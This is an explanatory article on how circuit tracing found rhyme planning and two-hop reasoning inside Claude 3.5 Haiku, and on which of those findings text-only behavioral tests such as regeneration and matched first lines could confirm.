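# Rhyme planning and two-hop reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku: what circuit tracing showed and what behavioral tests could have shown

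## The two findings and what counts as evidence for them

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a large language model, a program that continues the text it receives. The AI company Anthropic released it in October 2024 as the lightweight model in its range. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of the model's internal computations. They used a method they call circuit tracing, which maps how parts of a model influence one another as it produces an output. Two of the study's examples concern whether the model chooses the last word of a line of verse in advance, and whether it works out an unstated step in a geography question before answering.

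In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They concluded that "rabbit" and other possible endings were active inside the model before it started the second line, and that it then wrote the line to end with one of them. They also gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas. They concluded that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step, and that a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed.

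Anyone can see the rhyme and the correct answer in the model's output. The team used circuit tracing to give an account of how the model produced them, but a well-chosen set of prompts might have established some of that account. To find out which parts, we need to know how a model generates text and then break each finding into separate claims.

### How a model writes a line

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, and special characters such as the line break. From the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The second line of the couplet therefore takes one run per token, and this process doesn't require the model to plan "rabbit" before the run that has to produce it.

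As the model runs, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token in the text. A stack of layers revises these numbers one layer at a time. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token separately. Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model's computation at a token can't use results from later tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the newest token into probabilities for the next token.

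All the earlier text therefore stays available. When the model reaches the end of the second line, it can still use "grab it" to find a rhyme at that point. It can also use whatever it computed at the line break, six words earlier. The only output due at the line break is the first word of the new line, "His", so if the activations there also carry information about rabbits, that looks like preparation for the rhyme.

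The model answers the Dallas prompt without writing any intermediate words, so if it works out Texas, it must do so in its layers before it writes anything. Researchers call this latent reasoning, as opposed to reasoning written out step by step.

### The couplet: planning or improvisation

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for this couplet. A model can improvise, producing one token after another and picking "rabbit" or "habit" only at the final position, or it can plan, settling on "rabbit" first and picking each earlier word so that the line can end with it.

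Planning in this sense has two parts. In forward planning, the model internally represents a later word, and that representation causes it to produce the word. In backward planning, the model uses the same representation to choose the words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) shows how forward planning can occur without backward planning, using the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would very likely come next whatever the capital was, so the model doesn't use the representation to choose that word.

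The rhyme finding then splits into three claims:

- (a) The model chooses the words before the rhyme to suit it.
- (b) The model represents particular candidate words, such as "rabbit", before the line begins.
- (c) That representation, at the line break, drives both the ending and the wording of the line.

Claim (a) can hold without (b). A model could work out again at every word which endings would still rhyme with "grab it", without ever storing a candidate. It could also prepare a sound without preparing a word. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) mostly study what they call rhyme families, sets of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". Evidence that a model has prepared a rhyme family doesn't show that it has prepared a specific word such as "rabbit".

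Claim (b) can be true without (c), because a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Someone reading its activations could probably predict several numbers ahead, even though the task requires no planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore separate the question of where information about a coming rhyme forms from the question of whether that information drives what the model writes. Establishing claim (c) requires an answer to the second question, and the claim also includes a specific location.

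Researchers set different standards for what counts as planning, which matters when one paper reports planning and another reports none. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes properties of the later word, and they consider causation when they ask whether the planning was successful. Hanna and Ameisen include causation in the definition. Nainani and colleagues set the strictest standard, under which suppressing the representation must change the next token, change at least one more word along the way, and remove the planned word from the output. If a model fixed on "rabbit" at the line break but would have written "His hunger was like a starving" regardless, it would be planning forward by Hanna and Ameisen's definition but not planning by Nainani and colleagues'. It makes sense to ask about the ending and the wording before it separately, and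 to use "forward planning" in the causal sense throughout.

### The Dallas question: bridge or shortcut

The Dallas question is a two-hop question, meaning that answering it takes two facts joined by a middle item that the question leaves out. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) calls this item the bridge entity. The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder in the paper's example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and Texas in the Dallas prompt.

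A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without using the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from an overlapping group, gives a practical criterion: a shortcut is possible where a model can answer correctly from only part of the question. The model might use only the starting item. Dallas and Austin presumably appear together in many documents, and a model could learn the association without using the fact that both are in Texas. The model might instead use only the relation, since a phrase like "the capital of the state" may make some city names likelier whichever city the question is about. A model could also have seen the whole sentence in training and memorized its ending.

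The claims for this finding are:

- (a) The model combines two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.
- (b) The answer passes through an internal representation of Texas.
- (c) A direct route from Dallas to Austin runs alongside.

The first two claims differ in what would refute them. If the model combines the facts, as claim (a) says, its answer should change when either fact does. For example, a model that had learned that Dallas was in Oklahoma should answer "Oklahoma City". Claim (b) says that an investigator could find something in the activations that represents Texas and change the answer by altering it. Claim (a) could be true and (b) false, because the model might combine the facts in a form so tangled that nobody could pick out Texas.

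Retellings can easily lose claim (c). Anthropic's post for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". In the more careful technical paper, Lindsey and colleagues write that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning. On that account, the model uses both reasoning and memory for this prompt, and a test that must attribute the answer to only one of them would misdescribe the model whatever the result. A year earlier, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had expected models to combine several pathways for one prediction, from shallow word association to multi-step reasoning, so they looked for signs of the two-step pathway even where another pathway mattered more to the output.

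### Why the text can leave the mechanism open

Two people can add 36 and 59 in different ways. One might add the ones, carry, and add the tens, while the other adds 60 to 36 and subtracts one. Both get 95, so you can't tell from the answer which method each person used.

The same goes for "Austin", which a model could reach through Texas or from a memorized pairing. It goes for the couplet too. A planner could write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" because it was heading for "rabbit" from the start. An improviser could get as far as "starving" for reasons of sense alone, and then find that "rabbit" fits the carrot, the hunger and the rhyme. (Even a run of lines whose early words suit their endings is open to more than one explanation, since couplets written by people have that property and a model learns from them.)

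Anthropic gives a reason to be cautious about a model's own account of how it reached an answer. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, but circuit tracing had shown two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. A model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and it learns to do arithmetic separately.

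Text can still help distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answer on one prompt, because they may give different answers on another. The person who rounds to 60 will probably be slower on 36 + 54, and the model with a memorized Dallas–Austin pairing will fail on towns that its training text never mentioned alongside the state capital. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that inputs and outputs alone cannot give a complete understanding of an AI system, because there are far too many possible inputs to cover and testers have to guess which ones are relevant. This is a strong argument about audits, where testers are looking for faults nobody has yet described. It is weaker here, because there are few rival mechanisms and testers can work out in advance where they would diverge.

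Some claims have no such diverging prompt. Suppose two models write identical lines in response to every possible opening, but one stores its rhyme at the line break and the other at the word "it" just before. We could not tell them apart from any amount of their text. The part of rhyme claim (c) that names the line break is a claim of this kind.

### What an investigator may be able to use

Which experiments an investigator can run depends on how much access the model's owner allows. The table starts with the least access and ends with the most demanding equipment, and gives an experiment that each level makes possible.

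| Access | What the investigator can do | An experiment on the two examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled text | Send a prompt, read the reply, repeat | Collect several hundred second lines for the carrot couplet and count the endings |
| Forced openings | Fix the first words of the reply and let the model go on | Start the line with "His hunger was a" and see which rhyme follows |
| Token probabilities | Read how likely the model makes each possible next token | Compare the probability of "Austin" with and without "Dallas" in the prompt |
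| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen text, then question it | Teach it an invented town in an invented province, and ask for the provincial capital |
| Activations | Record or overwrite the internal numbers at a chosen layer and token | Replace the activations at the line break with those from a couplet on another rhyme |
| Trained transcoder | Break activations into units that tend to match recognizable concepts, and trace influence between them | Find the units for Texas and follow what feeds them and what they feed |

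Writers on AI audits sort access more coarsely. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access (everything, including weights and fine-tuning). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, keep the same three levels. Both papers count token probabilities and neuron activations as grey-box, but the present question requires separating them. A token probability describes what the model is about to output, and many repeated samples would give a fair estimate of it, so an experiment that uses sampled text, forced openings or token probabilities is a text-only test. Activations describe the computation that produces the output. Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the investigator reads only text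 but has altered the model, and the altered model may behave differently from the original.

A transcoder requires more than access to a model's activations, because it is a substitute network that someone must train on them before any tracing can start. Maar and colleagues note that training the cross-layer kind used on Claude takes days on an expensive GPU for a single model of modest size. So an investigator who can read and overwrite activations may still have no transcoder, but many of the simpler experiments don't need one.

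Outsiders could only ever collect the kinds of evidence in the upper rows of the table for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains how to supply the opening words of a reply for Claude to continue. Token probabilities were harder to get. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the request field for them as "ignored", so a tester using that interface would have had to estimate them by counting samples. Outsiders can no longer sample text from the model either, at least on the platforms that Anthropic runs. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the model's retirement date as February 19, 2026 and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when they are retired. The company has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models, so its own staff could presumably study this one again. Everyone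 else has to work with other models, mostly ones whose weights are public, and a result from one of those applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku only as far as the two models work alike.

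## What circuit tracing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic owns the model, so its researchers had every kind of access in the table above, and they used the most demanding kind. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the study by Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method and measures how well it works, partly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and partly on a smaller, 18-layer research model. Both papers were published on the same day.

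The researchers build a simplified copy of the model for one prompt and use it to form a hypothesis about how the model got its answer. They then change something inside the real model and check whether the output changes as they expected. The copy can mislead them, so a finding based on the copy alone is weaker than one confirmed in the real model.

### Replacing the MLP layers

The neurons that make up an MLP layer are usually hard to interpret, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. The team therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose units, called features, often respond to one recognizable concept each.

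Each feature belongs to one layer. It takes a weighted sum of the activations that arrive at that layer, and it stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold. An active feature helps to imitate the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer, with separate weights for each one. If x(k) stands for the activations arriving at layer k, the features of that layer have the values

a(k) = JumpReLU( E(k) x(k) )

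where E(k) holds the weights and JumpReLU is the function that sets anything below the threshold to zero. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer k is the sum

D(1→k) a(1) + D(2→k) a(2) + … + D(k→k) a(k)

where D(j→k) holds the weights with which the features of layer j contribute to layer k.

The training objective penalizes differences between the imitation and the real MLP outputs. It also penalizes active features, so that only a small fraction of them are active at any token. The team trained transcoders of several sizes for Claude 3.5 Haiku and used the largest, with 30 million features, for both findings. On average, 235 of those features are active at a token. The imitation has a normalized error of 21.7%, where 0% would be perfect. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%.

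Errors like these build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with their best transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of the test cases, which excluded easy ones where the original was more than 80% confident. You can't use a copy to explain why a model wrote "Austin" if the copy might have written something else.

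So the team makes a new copy for each prompt. They run the real model on the prompt, record what happens inside it, and use that record to correct the copy. At every token and layer, they add back the transcoder's error as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also hold the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier token, at their recorded values. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.

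The copy is built to produce this match, so the match is not evidence that the copy works the same way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

Both corrections also hide parts of the computation. Nobody can interpret an error node, and error nodes dominate some graphs. When the team traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the refusal any further back. Holding attention fixed lets the copy show information moving from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the team could trace the answer "B" back to a feature active at option B, but the graph didn't show how the model had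 recognized 1945 as the right year, because that step happened in the attention layers.

### Drawing the graph

Once the attention patterns are fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight between the two. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to an Austin feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Austin feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. The team computes these products backward from the word the model produced and draws them as an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible output tokens, and its edges are the contributions.

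The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the team prunes it. They first measure how much each node influences the output through every path, including paths with many steps. If A is the table of direct edge strengths, scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, then A² gives the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. Total influence is the sum A + A² + A³ + …, and the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500, but many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

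Researchers do the rest by hand. They read passages in which a feature is active, label it, and group it with others that seem to do the same job on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. The labels can also be wrong. In their study of addition, they could plot what each feature did on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the plots revealed numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text alone. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. There is no such complete set of test cases for "Texas" or "rabbit", so we have to rely more on what happens when someone changes those features in the model.

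### Testing the graph in the real model

The real model contains no transcoder, so the team can't switch a feature off in it directly. Instead, they alter the model's MLP outputs by the amount the feature would contribute. To inhibit a feature, they usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. To inject one that wasn't active, they add its contribution, often at a strength well above what the feature normally reaches.

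Each feature contributes to many layers. If its contribution at layer 2 partly causes the activity at layer 3, adding both contributions during a run would count the same effect twice. The team avoids this with a technique called constrained patching. They choose a last layer for the intervention, precompute the altered MLP outputs for the layers up to that point, and hold the model to those values. After that layer, the model runs normally.

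The technique guarantees some of the results. Take a chain in which Dallas features excite Texas features, Texas features excite features for saying "Austin", and these make "Austin" more likely. If the team inhibits the Dallas features, the Texas features will almost certainly weaken, however the real model works, because the direct effect follows from the transcoder's own weights. The weakening is certain if the last layer of the intervention is also the layer where the Texas features take their input. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this first effect "for free". The later steps are a real test, since the model could respond in ways that the graph left out. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as their most important check. I think this is right only if specific changes count for more, because a large disturbance could change the model's answer without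 revealing much about how the model reached it.

These tests also leave some room for choice. The team tried several last layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect, and they call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they have to overcompensate because their features capture only part of the mechanism. A strong intervention might also push the model into a state it would never reach on ordinary text.

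Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. Over 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly by size. They then disturbed the 18-layer model and its copy in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph therefore predicts a feature's effects better in nearby layers than in distant ones, so long chains most need testing in the model.

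### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In the team's simplified graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas excite features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" excite a group the team labeled "say a capital", which is active when the model is about to name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both excite a "say Austin" group, and they also raise the probability of "Austin" directly.

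The labels simplify what the features respond to. One of the Texas features, for instance, responds to text about law and government in Texas. The team counted it as a Texas feature because the legal aspect is irrelevant to this prompt. But they settled the labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

They then inhibited the groups one at a time in the real model:

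- With the Dallas group inhibited, the Texas and "say Austin" groups became less active and "say a capital" hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- With the "capital" group inhibited, "say a capital" and "say Austin" became less active and Texas hardly changed.
- With "say a capital" inhibited, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

Constrained patching nearly guarantees that the Texas group will drop when Dallas is inhibited, so that drop adds little evidence. The outputs are more informative, because the model named the wrong capital when the team inhibited Dallas and stopped naming a capital when they inhibited "say a capital". This suggests that the model handles the place and the kind of answer separately and then puts them together, which supports claim (a), that it combines two facts. It doesn't show that the place information is represented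 as "Texas". A model with a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, plus a general tendency to name a capital after the word "capital", might well respond to these interventions in the same way.

The swap experiment addresses the possibility that the model had memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The team traced a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and found a matching graph with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and injected the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". A memorized link from Dallas could not have produced that answer.

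This is the best evidence for claim (b), that the answer passes through a representation of Texas. It also supports the second half of claim (a), because the team supplied a state and the model supplied its capital. The California features could also raise the probability of "Sacramento" directly. The inhibition results suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because when the team inhibited "say a capital", the remaining state information didn't produce a capital. A more direct check would be to inject the California features into a prompt that asks for something else about the state, such as its largest city, and see whether the model gives that instead of the capital.

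The team made similar swaps with features for other places, including some that aren't U.S. states, and these also changed the outputs. The places that weren't states required stronger interventions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that their features fit less naturally into a circuit that was working with states. If so, the role Texas plays in the circuit isn't open to any place with a capital by default, though the model can be forced to use other places in that role. The difference in strength might also have a more mundane cause, such as the transcoder capturing some places less completely than others.

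### The direct route from Dallas to Austin

The evidence for claim (c), the direct route, comes from the graph, where Dallas features have direct positive connections to Austin features in addition to the path through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues report similar parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

None of the interventions above isolates the direct route. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakens both routes, and the swap shows that a strong enough change to the state features can override whatever the direct route contributes. We can't tell from either result how much of the probability of "Austin" comes from each route. To find out, the team could have blocked the path through Texas without changing the Dallas features, then measured how much of the preference for "Austin" remained.

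A direct connection in a graph could also be an artifact of the transcoder. A cross-layer feature can write from an early layer straight to a late one, and training penalizes active features, so a transcoder may cover in one step what the model does in several. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a chain of Copenhagen features seven steps long. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. It also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. The researchers say that if the real model contains that loop, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

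So the direct connection from Dallas to Austin might be a shortcut that the model learned, or the transcoder might have shortened a longer computation. The shortcut is quite plausible, but claim (c) rests on the graph alone, without a test like the swap that supports claim (b).

The same bias makes the Texas step more credible. A transcoder that tends to shorten chains is more likely to omit an intermediate step than to invent one, yet the Texas step still appeared, and changing it changed the real model's output.

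### Rabbit and habit at the line break

For the carrot couplet, the team had the model write its most likely token at each step, then traced backward from the final word, "rabbit". They found that an important part of the circuit was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had expected the model to improvise.

The chain starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there excite others that represent rhymes with the sound "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features excite features for particular words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", which are active at the line break. The word features have positive connections to features at the end of the second line that make the model say "rabbit". The full graph also has groups for parts of words, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

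A first line about a carrot could activate a "rabbit" feature even without the rhyme, so finding that feature at the line break isn't much evidence of planning by itself. The "habit" feature is better evidence, because habits have nothing to do with carrots and the feature is active only because the word rhymes. Together with the connections from the rhyme features, this supports claim (b) of the rhyme finding, that the model represents particular candidate words before the second line begins. Representing only the rhyme family wouldn't explain the active word features, unless the team misread what those features respond to.

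To test whether the model uses these features, the team changed them at the line break and measured the probability of each possible last word. They inhibited the planned words and rhyme sounds, and in other runs they injected different words and sounds. These changes strongly influenced the last word. In Anthropic's version for general readers, the model ended the line with "habit" when the team suppressed "rabbit", and with "green" when they injected "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

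The switch to "habit" has more than one possible explanation. "Habit" may already have been the model's second choice at the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues describe it. Or the suppression may have lasted until the end of the line, and the model chose "habit" as another rhyme only then. The "green" result is harder to explain without a plan, because choosing a rhyme at the end of the line would not have produced that word.

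### Where the steering works

The team next tried the intervention at different tokens, one at a time. At each token, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, amplified the "green" feature, which they had found in a different poem, and recorded the probability that the line would end with a different word. The intervention changed this probability only at the line break.

The team mentions in passing that the planned-word features are active only at the line break, so suppressing "rabbit" at other tokens should have little effect. The "green" result is stronger evidence for the location named in claim (c). The team could inject "green" at any token, including ones much closer to the end of the line, but the injection worked only at the line break.

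In this couplet, we know that the model reads the plan from the line break, but the graph doesn't explain why it attends there. An injected word can affect the ending only if attention carries it from the line break to the last position, and the method takes the attention patterns as given. The team describes the test for this one couplet. Whether the line break plays the same role in other models is a question for later work on open models.

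### From the planned word to the rest of the line

To test whether the model also planned backward, using the stored word to shape the words before it, the team traced "like", a word from the middle of the line. The rabbit features at the line break appear in that graph too. They excite a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a" and lead to the word "like". When the team suppressed "rabbit" in the real model, the model changed the transition to one that suited "habit".

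The researchers then let the model rewrite the whole second line after each intervention, and drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each last word came up. The line's structure changed along with its ending. These experiments support claim (a), that the model chooses the earlier words to suit the rhyme, and the part of claim (c) about wording. They are more direct evidence than any collection of unaltered couplets could be, because the first line stayed the same and only the stored word changed.

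To see whether the effect held beyond this one couplet, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written a line ending in "peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", a line ending in "a lone white rabbit".

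In these lines, the injected word usually came last, even though it broke the rhyme. We would expect this if the model represents a target for the end of the line at the line break. A change of topic alone would explain the result less well. Injecting "green" might lead the model to write about meadows, but the word could then appear anywhere in the line, and the model would still need to find a rhyme.

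Not every line ended with the injected word. In a poem about rain, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which Lindsey and colleagues list among their examples of success. Either they counted some near misses or they included the row for its "green" line, which did end as intended. The hare line also suggests that the feature sometimes represents the idea of a rabbit, and the model picks the word later. This slightly complicates claim (b), which is about particular words, but matters less for claim (c), since the stored idea still shaped the line.

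The 70% measures how often the model follows a plan that someone else has put in place, not how often it makes its own.

### How often the method finds anything

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the team says that even there it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They ran the interventions after picking the examples, so the interventions test the explanation of each example, not the choice of examples. They call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample" and describe the case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts.

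Selecting prompts with readable graphs does little harm to the claims about single prompts. If the model answers "Sacramento" after the swap, that result holds no matter how many other prompts gave unreadable graphs. But the selection limits what we can say about the model in general. The Dallas experiments don't measure how often Claude 3.5 Haiku answers two-hop questions by way of the middle item, and the prompts with readable graphs may well be the ones where the model works in the most orderly way. Measuring that rate by circuit tracing would also be slow, because Anthropic estimates that understanding a circuit takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

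The team found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they suggest that the model may not always plan, or that it may have planned words for which the transcoder has no feature.

The second explanation is a serious possibility. Larger transcoders tend to split a concept into narrower ones, so even thirty million features may not cover every English word. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each feature for saying "during" was active on only some of them. If coverage of a common word is this patchy, the transcoder could easily miss a rarer word that the model had planned at a line break, and the plan would then be in the error nodes.

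The injections can't show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, because a model that follows an injected "rabbit" in a poem may or may not have planned a word of its own there. To measure that, an investigator would have to detect planned words without relying on the transcoder to have a feature for each one.

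## Testing rhyme planning from text alone

Anyone who can prompt a model can collect its couplets, but a high rhyme rate isn't evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen measured that rate in Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. They gave each model 985 first lines on 43 topics and checked whether its second line rhymed with the first. The version with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", count as rhymes. A model could reach the same score without planning, by choosing a rhyming word only when it got to the end of the line, so evidence of planning has to come from the words before the rhyme.

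Sometimes you can tell from reading a line whether the model seems to have planned its rhyme. Maar and colleagues print some lines by Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. After a first line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", one of its lines ends "a testament to stick" and another "impervious to trick". The openings suit an old house but the endings make little sense, as we would expect if the model had ignored the rhyme until the last word. After a first line ending in "softly weep", all five printed lines end in "keep", and one reads "While the bravest souls their hidden sorrows keep". The model put the object before the verb, so the line needed a verb at the end. That looks like planning, although the model could also have learned this word order as a general feature of verse.

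### Hiding the first line

Maar and colleagues turned this kind of reading into a measurement called the regeneration test. After a model writes the second line of a couplet, the researchers remove the first line and the last word of the second, then have the same model supply a new last word. One of their examples would leave "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer contains any mention of a brick or request for a rhyme, so if the model still tends to supply words in "-ick", the remaining words must make them more likely.

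The test covered 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. It used ten rhyme families with 20 first lines each. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every first line, or 1,000 couplets per rhyme family. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. The paper shows the rates only in a bar chart, so it's hard to tell exactly how far above chance they were.

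A model will sometimes rhyme by chance, because some words end many lines of verse whatever came before them. For lines written to rhyme with one family, the researchers counted how often the new word fell into each of the other nine families and used the average as their baseline. Over all ten families, this treats common and rare rhymes fairly, because a model that ends many lines in "-ight" raises both its score on the "-ight" couplets and the baseline on the other nine sets.

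The baseline doesn't control for topic, though. One of Hanna and Ameisen's first lines is "A promise made in shadows, torn by dawn's deceitful light", and Qwen3 8B followed it with "A vow once whispered fades into the night". Even with the first line hidden, "night" is the obvious word to finish the second. The second line stayed with the theme of the first, and a common word on that theme happens to rhyme with "light". A model that ignored the rhyme until the last word would pass the test on this couplet. Since each family has only 20 first lines, a few couplets like this could raise the average noticeably.

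Topic probably isn't the whole explanation. When Maar and colleagues steered models toward a different rhyme under the same first line, the regenerated words favored the new rhyme at close to the usual rate. That test requires access to activations, so someone with only text would need a different control.

The test also can't show that preparation began early, because the researchers remove only the last word. A model that settles on "night" only near the end of the line, and writes "in the" to lead up to it, would pass. The test accepts any word in the right rhyme family, so it can't show that the model had prepared a particular word. The researchers also include second lines that didn't originally rhyme, so a model that rarely rhymes gets a low score even if it prepares well whenever it does rhyme.

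### Cutting the line earlier

An investigator could learn more about timing by removing more of the second line. In an early-stopping test, the investigator cuts that line after k words, samples many endings, and repeats this for each k. The test measures different things depending on whether the first line stays in the prompt.

If the first line stays, most samples for the carrot couplet at k = 0, when the model has written nothing yet, will probably end in "rabbit" or "habit", because "grab it" has few good rhymes. The ending is fairly predictable, but it would be just as predictable with an improviser, so this is weak evidence that the model plans.

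The same experiment can still rule out the account in which the model selects only "rabbit" at the line break and always ends the line with it. A model's activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so they are the same in every sample, apart from small numerical noise. The samples differ because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If that account were true, nearly every sample would end in "rabbit", so we could reject it from the text alone if 40% ended in "habit". That result would be consistent with Lindsey and colleagues' account, because they found both words active at the line break.

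With the first line hidden, the investigator can extend the regeneration test by cutting the second line off earlier. The investigator might give the model "His hunger was like a", then "His hunger was like", then "His hunger was", and record how often each leads to "rabbit". If even the shortest version leads to "rabbit" more often than chance or topic would explain, the preparation had begun by the third word. If it doesn't, the preparation may still have begun by then, because a model could settle the rhyme at the line break and then write three words that suit almost any ending. The test therefore gives only the latest point at which preparation can have begun.

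Maar and colleagues removed only the last word, so their results can't show how the effect changes with earlier cuts.

### Matched first lines and forced openings

To control for topic, an investigator can use pairs of first lines that are identical except for their last words, which are near-synonyms. For example, "The boy stayed home from school, for he was sick" can be paired with the same line ending in "ill". The topic is the same, but a rhyming second line would end in a word like "quick" after "sick" and a word like "still" after "ill".

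The investigator collects second lines written for both endings, "ill" and "sick", then hides the first lines, removes the last word of each second line and has the model supply a new one. Some of the new words will be "pill" because the lines are about illness, but that applies equally to both sets. If lines written for "ill" lead to "-ill" words more often than lines written for "sick", topic can't be the reason. The model must have chosen earlier words partly to suit the rhyme, which is claim (a).

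Forced openings allow a second check, this time with the first line in view. The investigator takes an opening that the model wrote to follow the line ending in "ill", places it after the line ending in "sick", and lets the model finish. If the model plans its rhymes, these swaps should produce more missed rhymes, or more rhymes that make no sense. If it improvises, the openings should be interchangeable, because it wrote them without regard to the rhyme. Raters who don't know which first line each opening came from would have to judge whether the rhymes make sense.

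The opening of a line can also suit one rhyming word better than another. "His hunger was like a starving" leads to "rabbit", and "His hunger was a powerful" leads to "habit". If an investigator forced the second opening, Claude 3.5 Haiku would very likely write "habit". That would show that the model adapts to the preceding text, which we would expect whether or not it plans its rhymes. It would be more interesting if the model wrote "rabbit" even though it didn't fit the opening, but the carrot in the first line might have made "rabbit" likely at that moment, without any earlier plan.

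### Articles and verbs that depend on a later word

The choice between "a" and "an" gives a simpler test, because it depends on the word that comes next. A model that reliably writes "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "plumber" must have some information about the noun before writing it.

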